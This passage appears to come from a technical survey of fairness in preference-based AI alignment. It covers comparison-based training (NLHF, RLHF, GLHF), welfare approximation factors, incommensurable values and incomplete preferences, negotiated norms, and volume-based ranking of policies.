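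Asking the same person the same question repeatedly reveals how strong a preference is. Aiyer and Shao prove that, to rank models correctly by average utility when the smallest gap between two averages is Δ, the number of repetitions for each user and task needs to grow only in proportion to log(1/Δ). The obvious method, which estimates each person's utility gap and averages the estimates, can need a number proportional to 1/Δ². It rounds impossible estimates down to the largest possible gap, and this pulls the average away from the truth. A better method counts W wins in d comparisons and estimates the gap as

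(1/β)[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))].

On average, this equals the first d terms of an infinite series for the true gap, so its error shrinks exponentially as d grows, at a rate that depends on β. For someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0, ten comparisons bring the average error below 0.01 if β = 1, but a hundred comparisons still leave an error of about 0.08 if β = 5. The method also needs each repetition to be a fresh choice, but a person who remembers their last answer may repeat it.

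### A good average can leave a minority with nothing

All these results concern average utility, and a policy can achieve the highest possible average while failing many of its users. Suppose 60 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B, and the other 40 per cent get the reverse. At β = 5, A wins about 60 per cent of comparisons, so NLHF always gives A, as does RLHF. Average utility is then 0.6, the highest possible, but 40 per cent of users get 0.

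| Policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (NLHF and RLHF) | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Even lottery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

NLHF always chooses A here because any lottery that sometimes gives B loses to one that always gives A. This achieves the best possible mean, so NLHF's distortion is 1, but it has no finite approximation factor for Nash or max-min welfare. The even lottery is within a factor of 1.2 of the best under every symmetric concave welfare function. NLHF does randomise when majorities form a cycle, which may incidentally benefit a minority.

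Letting users pick their favourite of several responses from the NLHF policy would not help, because every response would be A. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* proves that a different training objective makes extra responses useful. For any k, there is a policy such that users who see k independent responses from it prefer one of them to a single response from any rival model with probability at least k/(k + 1). No method can guarantee a higher probability in general. This guarantee still measures the share of users who are satisfied, not how much the others lose.

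### What the same data can say about Nash and max-min welfare

Gölz and colleagues leave fairness as an open question, and the later papers on their model bound average utility, either over everyone or within groups. But a simple construction shows how little one comparison per user can guarantee for the other objectives.

At β = 5, the same 60/40 split would appear if every user valued A at 0.08 and B at 0. Always giving A would then be best under every welfare function in the class, and an even lottery would halve everyone's utility. A developer with one comparison per user cannot tell these two populations apart.

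With many responses, the loss can be much larger. Suppose there are m responses, one of them special, and each user values some at 1 and the rest at 0. Slightly less than half the users like everything except the special response. Each of the others likes the special response and one more, with these second choices spread equally over the remaining responses. With the right group sizes, every comparison between two responses splits evenly, so the data do not identify the special one. A developer who knew which it was could give it half the time, and every user would get an expected value of at least 1/2. Without that knowledge, whatever lottery the developer chooses, the special response may be the one with the lowest probability. Some users then like only that response and the second least likely one, and they get at most 2/m.

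The factor for max-min welfare is therefore at least m/4 for every β. So with one comparison per user, as with full rankings, the worst-case factor for the whole class grows in proportion to the number of responses, and a uniform lottery achieves that rate.

Pairwise comparisons can also lead to low Nash welfare. In the same example, a developer who cannot identify the special response can do no better than a uniform lottery, which gives slightly more than half the users 2/m and the rest almost 1. The geometric mean is then at most √(2/m), although 1/2 was possible, so it falls short by a factor of at least √(m/8). For 10,000 responses, that factor is at least 35, whereas with full rankings a lottery can guarantee a factor of at most 21.8. Unlike separate comparisons from different people, full rankings show which responses the same person likes.

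Collecting more data from each person can supply the missing information. Two comparisons per person can be enough under the structural conditions that Ge and colleagues and others have studied. Halpern and colleagues add that asking people to pick the best of three responses can also identify the distribution of preferences in some models, and that the time people take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when utilities are known and linear in a response's features, protecting the worst-off person is a special case of maximising total welfare subject to limits on harm. The main obstacle to max-min training in that setting is therefore missing information about people rather than a lack of optimisation methods.

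Pairwise comparisons may never reveal some concerns about equality. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) considers a person who wants benefits spread widely over many decisions. A question about a single decision cannot show how benefits are spread over all of them, and the paper proves that in some settings no such question can detect this preference.

### Different lotteries for different groups

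The 60/40 conflict disappears if the model can identify which group a user belongs to, because it can then give A to the majority and B to the minority, and everyone gets 1. Services with user accounts often have this information in saved instructions or past conversations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this information to extend NLHF's guarantee from the whole population to many groups at once.

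The developer lists the groups before training, and they may overlap. A user might be over 50, a parent and a coffee expert, but can receive only one lottery. Training a separate policy for each combination of K groups could require 2^K policies, most of them with little data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, GLHF, keeps only one lottery and one weight per group:

1. A user arrives, and the algorithm takes a weighted average of the lotteries for all the groups that the user belongs to.
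2. It shows the user two responses. In the more efficient version, it draws one of them from this average and the other at random from the rest.
3. The user's choice updates the lottery and the weight of each of those groups.
4. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

The result comes with a certificate for each group. It states that no fixed lottery within the KL limit beats the policy among the group's members by more than a small margin, ε, measured as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The straight-line bounds then apply within each group. If D is NLHF's optimal factor, such as 2.53 at β = 5, each group's average utility is at least

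(best average from one fixed lottery for that group)/D − 2ε/β.

ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Tp), where T is the number of comparisons and p is the group's share of the population. A group one tenth as large therefore needs ten times as many comparisons in total for the same margin. The number of groups matters much less because it enters only through a logarithm.

The guaranteed margins are loose at realistic sample sizes. With four responses, six groups, 95 per cent confidence and a KL limit of 0.5, the formula requires about two million comparisons to guarantee a margin of 0.1 for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. With 3,000 comparisons, it guarantees nothing for that group.

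In experiments, the method needed far less data. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulated one comparison for each person in the training set, and measured distortion on held-out ratings. The six groups were the whole population and five groups defined by age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second study, an AI model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

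| Policy | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with one group for everybody | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, ignoring the data served the worst-off group better than NLHF did. NLHF raised the population's average utility but lowered the average in several groups. In these runs the simulated choices followed the ratings without noise, a case where the theoretical factor is infinite. With noise at β = 4, the coffee figures were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. Both studies use a single question with a handful of options, so they do not test whether the method works across the range of prompts a chatbot receives.

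The groupwise guarantee means that, with enough data, GLHF gives every group at least 1/D of the highest average utility that any shared lottery could give it. If each group counts as one stakeholder whose utility is its members' average, the scaling argument used for approximate majorization then implies that GLHF comes within a factor D of the best shared lottery under every symmetric concave welfare function of these averages. This factor does not depend on the inhomogeneity I, because one group's favourite response no longer takes probability away from another's.

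That gain depends on how much group membership reveals about preferences. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the policy can do no better than a shared lottery, and Brodkey and colleagues prove that D is then still the best possible factor. If a group's members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. A person who disagrees with the rest of their groups may still get nothing, as with maximising the minimum over groups.

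## Values that are not cardinal utilities (1986–2026)

The guarantees so far represent each stakeholder's values with one number per response. They assume that these numbers share a unit and a zero, that a large enough chance of a good result can make up for a small chance of a terrible one, and that a stakeholder can compare any two responses. People's values may violate any of these assumptions, and some violations weaken the guarantees far more than others.

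### Units that nobody can compare

In the three-response example, a lottery with probabilities (p₁, p₂, p₃) gives utilities (12p₁, 4p₂, p₃). Multiplying the second stakeholder's utilities by 3 and the third's by 12 changes nobody's ranking of lotteries, but the utilities become (12p₁, 12p₂, 12p₃). Every lottery now has a total of 12, and the uniform lottery gives everyone 4. It maximises the sum, the geometric mean, the minimum and every other symmetric concave welfare function at once, because no unequal split of the same total has larger prefix sums.

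The three objectives therefore conflicted only because of the numbers 12, 4 and 1. The conflict is real if those numbers measure something real, such as hours saved, but an artefact if they are the arbitrary scales of three reward models.

A developer who cannot tell which is true can still promise something. Take each stakeholder's favourite response and draw one of these n responses with equal probability. Let mᵢ be stakeholder i's utility from their favourite. If no utility is negative, the mixture U gives stakeholder i at least mᵢ/n, while no lottery V gives them more than mᵢ. So nU is at least as good as V for every person, and

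W(U) ≥ W(nU)/n ≥ W(V)/n.

This is the scaling argument behind approximate majorization. It still holds when one person's utilities are multiplied by a positive number, and that person's favourite stays the same. The mixture therefore has an approximation factor of at most n for every symmetric concave welfare function and every choice of units. The developer needs to know only one favourite per person.

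No lottery can guarantee a smaller factor in general, for the same reason that voting rules are limited when utilities are unrestricted. If each stakeholder values only their own response, some stakeholder's response has probability at most 1/n, and that person's unit may be worth M times each other person's. The best sum is then M, but the lottery's expected sum is at most M/n + 1, so the ratio approaches n as M grows.

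The guarantee may be better in a particular problem. If everyone gets at least mᵢ/α, the same proof gives a factor of α. If somebody gets less, a large enough unit for that person will push the factor for the sum above α. A developer who knows nothing about the units should therefore measure what each person gets as a share of that person's maximum, and make the smallest share as large as possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky's bargaining rule is based on the same idea. In the food example, an even split gives both people 71 per cent of their maximum, so its factor is at most 1.41 whatever the units, compared with 1.12 for the best compromise when the units were known.

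Even a rough comparison of units helps a lot when there are many stakeholders. Suppose each person's true utilities are between 1 and R times the assumed ones. The chosen lottery then produces at least its assumed welfare, and no alternative produces more than R times its assumed welfare, so an approximation factor of α becomes at most αR. If the logarithmic theorem gives a factor of 20 and the units are right to within a factor of 10, the guaranteed factor is 200. With no comparison of units and a million stakeholders who all have different favourites, the factor may be a million.

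### Who decides where zero is

Now keep the original units and add 10 to everyone's utility from every response. The same lotteries look very different:

| Lottery | Factor for the whole class | Factor after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | None finite | 1.15 |
| Uniform | 2.25 | 1.18 |
| Max-min optimum | 5.33 | 1.30 |
| Always the third response | None finite | 1.35 |

Always giving the first response now has the best factor in the table, even though it leaves two people no better off than before. Goel and colleagues avoid this by measuring gains over a baseline. The table shows what happens if the developer lowers that baseline by 10.

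If some outcomes are worse than the baseline, the approximation factor may stop making sense. When the best achievable minimum is −10, coming within a factor of 2 would mean reaching −5, which is impossible. Harms can ruin the guarantee even when the best values are positive. Suppose response A is worth 2M to one stakeholder and −M to another, and response B is worth 1 to each. The best sum is M and the best minimum is 1. To keep the minimum above zero, a lottery must give A a probability below 1/(M + 1), so its expected sum is below 3. At M = 3,000, the best sum is more than 1,000 times that of any such lottery, even with only two stakeholders.

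Excluding every policy that leaves someone below zero makes the theorem hold again, but the choice of zero then matters more. For example, a school counsellor might have given a student help worth 6, while the chatbot now in use gives help worth 2 and a new policy would give help worth 5. The new policy is allowed if zero is set at the chatbot's level, because the student gains 3, but excluded if zero is set at the counsellor's level, because the student loses 1.

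The developer has an interest in the lower baseline. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss theories in which an agreement is fair if everyone gains relative to a bargaining position that was itself fair. On that view, the status quo can serve as the baseline only if it is fair. But people who disagree about how to share gains may disagree just as much about what counts as a fair bargaining position.

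### Rights and lexical priority

Some people refuse certain trade-offs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two forms of this refusal that the philosopher James Griffin distinguished in 1986. One value "trumps" another if any amount of it, however small, outranks any amount of the other. This is also called lexical priority, after alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Griffin's weaker form, "discontinuity", includes cases in which *enough* of one value outranks any amount of another.

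Ordinary utilities can represent that case of discontinuity. If a person has amounts a and b of two goods, the utility a + b/(1 + b) makes one unit of the first good worth more than any amount of the second, since b/(1 + b) never reaches 1. The theorem then applies.

Trumping is incompatible with expected utility once there is risk. Suppose a stakeholder assigns utility 1 to a useful answer, 0 to no answer and −M to the disclosure of their medical records, where M > 0. If they maximise expected utility, they will accept a useful answer that carries a risk of disclosure whenever the risk is below 1/(M + 1). Someone for whom privacy trumps convenience accepts no such risk, so no finite M represents their preferences.

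Mixing policies is then the wrong remedy. If one policy in an even mixture of ten always discloses the records, the mixture discloses them a tenth of the time. The theorem relies on the mixture keeping a tenth of each policy's benefits, but this stakeholder still objects to those disclosures.

A developer can instead remove the forbidden responses before optimising. Lotteries over the remaining responses still form a convex set, so the theorem holds for them. However, the guarantee does not measure the welfare lost to the veto, because it compares a policy only with other permitted policies. If a veto removed the first response in the running example, the best sum would fall from 12 to 4, and a policy that achieved 4 would have a factor of 1. Several vetoes together may remove every response.

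An absolute ban on risk is hard to enforce in a language model. Under the usual KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce, so the developer needs a filter as well as training, and the filter must never fail. A limit of one violation per million conversations is more realistic, and it keeps the set of permitted policies convex. But over a billion conversations it allows a thousand violations, so a stakeholder who accepts it has agreed to a trade-off.

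Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example where a veto seems reasonable. Most users may say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could still have the power to reject this under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle that rules should be ones nobody can reasonably reject. If utilities were summed instead, enough users could outweigh the copyright holders.

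### Preferences with gaps

A stakeholder may also be unable to say which of two options is better. Some philosophers call values incommensurable when people can rank them but cannot say by how much one exceeds the other. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz used the word in a stronger sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as applying to two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

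The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better to them, and a slightly higher salary for the lawyer may not settle the choice. If the two careers were exactly equal, the raise would make the legal career better, so they are not equal either. This small-improvement argument rules out a single utility function, which would have to rank one career higher or the two as equal.

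In 2002 Ruth Chang argued that such options are still comparable, through a fourth relation that she called parity. Her "chaining argument" starts with an artist who is clearly worse than Mozart and improves that artist's work in one respect by small steps, until it is as good as Michelangelo's. The original artist is comparable to Mozart, and Chang held that no single small step of this kind can make comparable artists incomparable. So Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal.

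Chang's argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with" as the puzzle exploits the vagueness of "heap". *Parity and Comparability* raises a different worry, that the principle about small steps may assume what Chang wants to prove.

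Raz also pointed out that most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to give up a friend, and took this as a sign that friendship and money are incomparable. Chang, in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, rejects that conclusion. People may refuse because they think a friend is worth far more than the money, which would mean they have compared the two.

Whether the gaps are parity, incomparability or vagueness matters less to a planner than whether a mathematical object can represent them. One candidate is a range of values for each option, where one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005) proves that ranges cannot represent parity.

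Ranges cannot represent the two careers if a raise improves each one but no version of law is better or worse than any version of music. Because a raise improves law, the range for law with a raise must start above the top of the range for law. It must also start no higher than the top of the range for music, or law with a raise would be better than music. The top for music is therefore above the top for law. The range for music with a raise starts above the top for music, so it also starts above the top for law. That makes music with a raise better than law, contrary to the assumption.

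A set of utility functions does better than a single function. Suppose one function scores law at 10, or 11 with the raise, and music at 1, or 2 with the raise, while a second function swaps the two careers' scores. If the person prefers an option only when both functions score it higher, they prefer either career with the raise to the same career without it, but cannot rank law against music. Some patterns of value, such as trumping under risk, cannot be represented by any such set of ordinary utility functions.

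### Should people fill the gaps?

Utility theorists reply that rational people would complete their preferences, because gaps can leave them worse off. Suppose A+ is slightly better than A, and someone cannot rank either against B. They might trade A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with less than they started with. Johan Gustafsson used a "money pump" of this kind in 2022 to argue for complete preferences.

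Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with 2023 work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. A person who never accepts an option worse than one they have already turned down will refuse the last trade, and so avoid the loss without completing their preferences. Thornley was asking how advanced AI systems will behave and took no position on what rationality requires, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that it does not require complete preferences. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

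The online essay *Why Not Subagents?* gives a stronger reply. It describes how agents with incomplete preferences may tend to make commitments that complete them. Suppose a musician prefers a good law firm to a weak one but cannot rank either against a modest orchestra. A coin toss decides which firm offers a job, and the musician would toss another coin to choose between the offer and the orchestra. Each firm then has a 25 per cent chance and the orchestra 50 per cent. A plan to accept the good firm, and otherwise join the orchestra, gives a 50 per cent chance of each. This plan is better because it moves the weak firm's 25 per cent to the good firm and leaves the orchestra's chance unchanged. But anyone who follows it behaves as if they ranked the orchestra between the two firms.

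This is a good argument for planning ahead, provided the musician can predict their later choices and commit to them. It is a weaker argument for treating the completed ranking as a record of the musician's interests, because the ranking depends on the offers. If the coin toss had been between an excellent orchestra and the modest one, with the weak firm as the alternative, the same reasoning could have led the musician to choose the weak firm over the modest orchestra, the opposite of the first plan.

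### A guarantee for every admissible utility

If a developer leaves the gaps unspecified, the guarantee must hold for every utility function in each stakeholder's set. A million stakeholders with two functions each produce 2^1,000,000 combinations, but the mixture of favourites works for all of them. If the sets contain N functions in total, the mixture draws with equal probability from those functions' favourite responses. As long as no utility is negative, this gives each function at least 1/N of its maximum in expectation. By the earlier proof, the factor is then at most N for every symmetric concave welfare function, every combination and every choice of units.

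The sets may be infinite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If one function measures freedom and another measures security, the set can include every weighted average of the two. A lottery that achieves half the maximum freedom and half the maximum security also achieves at least half the maximum of any weighted average, so the developer needs to count only two functions.

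A single stakeholder with incomplete preferences can pose the same problem as K stakeholders who want different things. If the stakeholder has K admissible functions and each assigns value to a different response, no lottery over responses can guarantee more than 1/K of the maximum.

The guarantee may also not be what the person needs. Tossing a coin between emigrating and staying has a factor of 2 in the example, but hardly anyone would want an assistant to decide that way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help people make an informed choice and not pretend to know which option is better.

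Preferences can also change in response to the policy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so a system can score well by shaping what its users want. A developer could count users' utility functions from both before and after the change. That would stop a policy from scoring well only by changing what its users want, but it would give preferences the system had produced the same standing as the ones people started with.

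### Agreed norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences should be the target. A preference is only a ranking of one option over another, and the values behind it, such as honesty or health, are the reasons for that ranking. They note that people who rate responses for RLHF usually judge whether an answer meets a standard like harmlessness, so the sum of their ratings does not necessarily measure anyone's welfare. If most raters do not notice a form of discrimination, the average rating will not reflect it, so it may be better to give more weight to the people it affects.

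They propose that each AI system follow norms that stakeholders negotiate to suit its role. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* supports their description of the field. It examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. This does not show that negotiated norms would work better.

One objection concerns how many people must agree to a norm. If a majority is enough, 60 per cent of people could adopt a norm that exploits the other 40 per cent, but if everyone must agree, people with different values may never adopt any norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people *would* accept under fair conditions, and that people can use separate systems where one person's use does little harm to others. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everybody's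 welfare. This seems right for basic limits on harm, but predicting what people would accept requires much of the information about their interests that was already missing.

Norms can also permit many answers to the same question. These answers may all be honest, lawful and harmless but benefit different people, so choosing among them raises the original problem again, within a smaller set of responses.

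### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues still aim to combine everyone's preferences, but they use only how each person ranks the policies. Their method represents each policy as a list of how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. These lists form a polytope, a convex body with flat sides, and a person's average reward from a policy is a weighted sum of its frequencies. A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the polytope's volume occupied by policies that the person likes no better than the one being ranked. Changing the unit or zero of someone's rewards does not change these ranks.

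For a single prompt with three responses, the polytope is a triangle of lotteries. If a stakeholder values only one response and a lottery gives it probability p, the lotteries the stakeholder prefers form a smaller triangle with sides 1 − p times as long. That triangle covers (1 − p)² of the area, so the lottery's rank is 1 − (1 − p)². The uniform lottery has a rank of 5/9 for each of the three stakeholders in the running example, whatever units each one uses. Voting rules can then use these ranks.

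| Rule | What it looks for | Outcome in the three-response example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile fairness | The highest rank that everyone can have at once | The uniform lottery |
| Borda count | The largest sum of ranks | The uniform lottery |
| Approval at 75 per cent | The most people for whom the rank is at least 75 per cent | Two responses at one half each, and nothing for the third stakeholder |
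| Plurality | The most people who get their favourite policy | One response every time |
| Proportional veto core | A policy that no group can block | Many lotteries, including the uniform one |

In the veto core, a group's power to block is proportional to its size. For example, 60 per cent of people can block a policy if they all prefer more than 40 per cent of the polytope to it. The algorithm finds an unblocked policy by having each person in turn remove about 1/n of the polytope's volume, starting with the policies they like least. The result depends on the order of turns. In the running example, the method ends near the lottery (0.18, 0.24, 0.58), which favours the stakeholder who went last.

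Quantile fairness has the strongest guarantee for individuals. However many people there are, some policy does at least as well for each of them as 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of all policies. The policy at the polytope's centre of gravity meets this bound, because a 1960 theorem of Branko Grünbaum shows that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

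With ℓ responses to one prompt, the exact guarantee is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1), or 4/9 for three responses. No policy can do better if each stakeholder objects to a different response and is indifferent among the rest, because some response must have a probability of at least 1/ℓ. In Alamdari and colleagues' example, each stakeholder values a different response instead. With three responses, the uniform lottery's rank is then 5/9, which is above 4/9, so showing the limit requires the case where each stakeholder objects to a different response.

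The centre of gravity doesn't depend on people's preferences, so the algorithm searches for a better policy. It picks a rank q, computes the reward each person needs to reach it, and uses a linear program to check whether one policy can give everyone that much. It then raises or lowers q and repeats. Any policy that reaches q for everyone also achieves at least a fraction q of the best Borda score, since no person's rank can exceed 1.

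Other rules are harder to compute. Finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8, and for plurality, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation unless P equals NP. Integer programming still solved the test problems in under ten minutes. In these problems, up to ten people disagreed about which of five warehouses an inspector should monitor. The table shows the results when each of five people cared about a different warehouse. A lower Gini index is better, and both columns use each person's rewards, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

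| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Max-min, with ties settled by the next worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Approval at 90 per cent | 0.079 | 0.529 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 |

The comparison favours the ranking rules. The researchers multiplied people's penalties by random scales that could differ twentyfold. The utilitarian and max-min rules used those scales, which the rescaling then removed. This test is appropriate if the scales are arbitrary, but not if some people really had twenty times as much at stake.

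### What a rank leaves out

A lottery can rank well for a stakeholder and still give them very little utility. Suppose there are 100 responses and each of 100 stakeholders values only one of them. The uniform lottery gives each stakeholder 1 per cent of their maximum utility, yet each prefers it to 63 per cent of all lotteries. Quantile fairness therefore guarantees each stakeholder a minimum rank, but not any fixed share of their maximum utility.

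Volumes also depend on how the developer lists the options. If an exact copy of the first response is added to the three-response example, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and lotteries that serve the first stakeholder well take up a larger share of it. The lottery that maximises the lowest rank now gives the first response and its copy a combined probability of about 53 per cent, up from 33. The copy adds no new utility vectors, so it cannot change any lottery's approximation factor. To avoid comparing people's units, the method has to assume that equal volumes of policies deserve equal weight.

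This assumption is hard to defend for a language model, which can phrase the same answer in countless ways. The method is also far from handling a problem as large as a language model's, since Alamdari and colleagues say it needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, situations and actions. When many policies tie, they choose the one with the highest total reward, which reintroduces comparisons between people. They also expect that people could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as under most voting rules.

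Freedman's jury of personal reward models votes on a few candidate responses, so it needs no volume calculations, but the outcome depends on which candidates are included.
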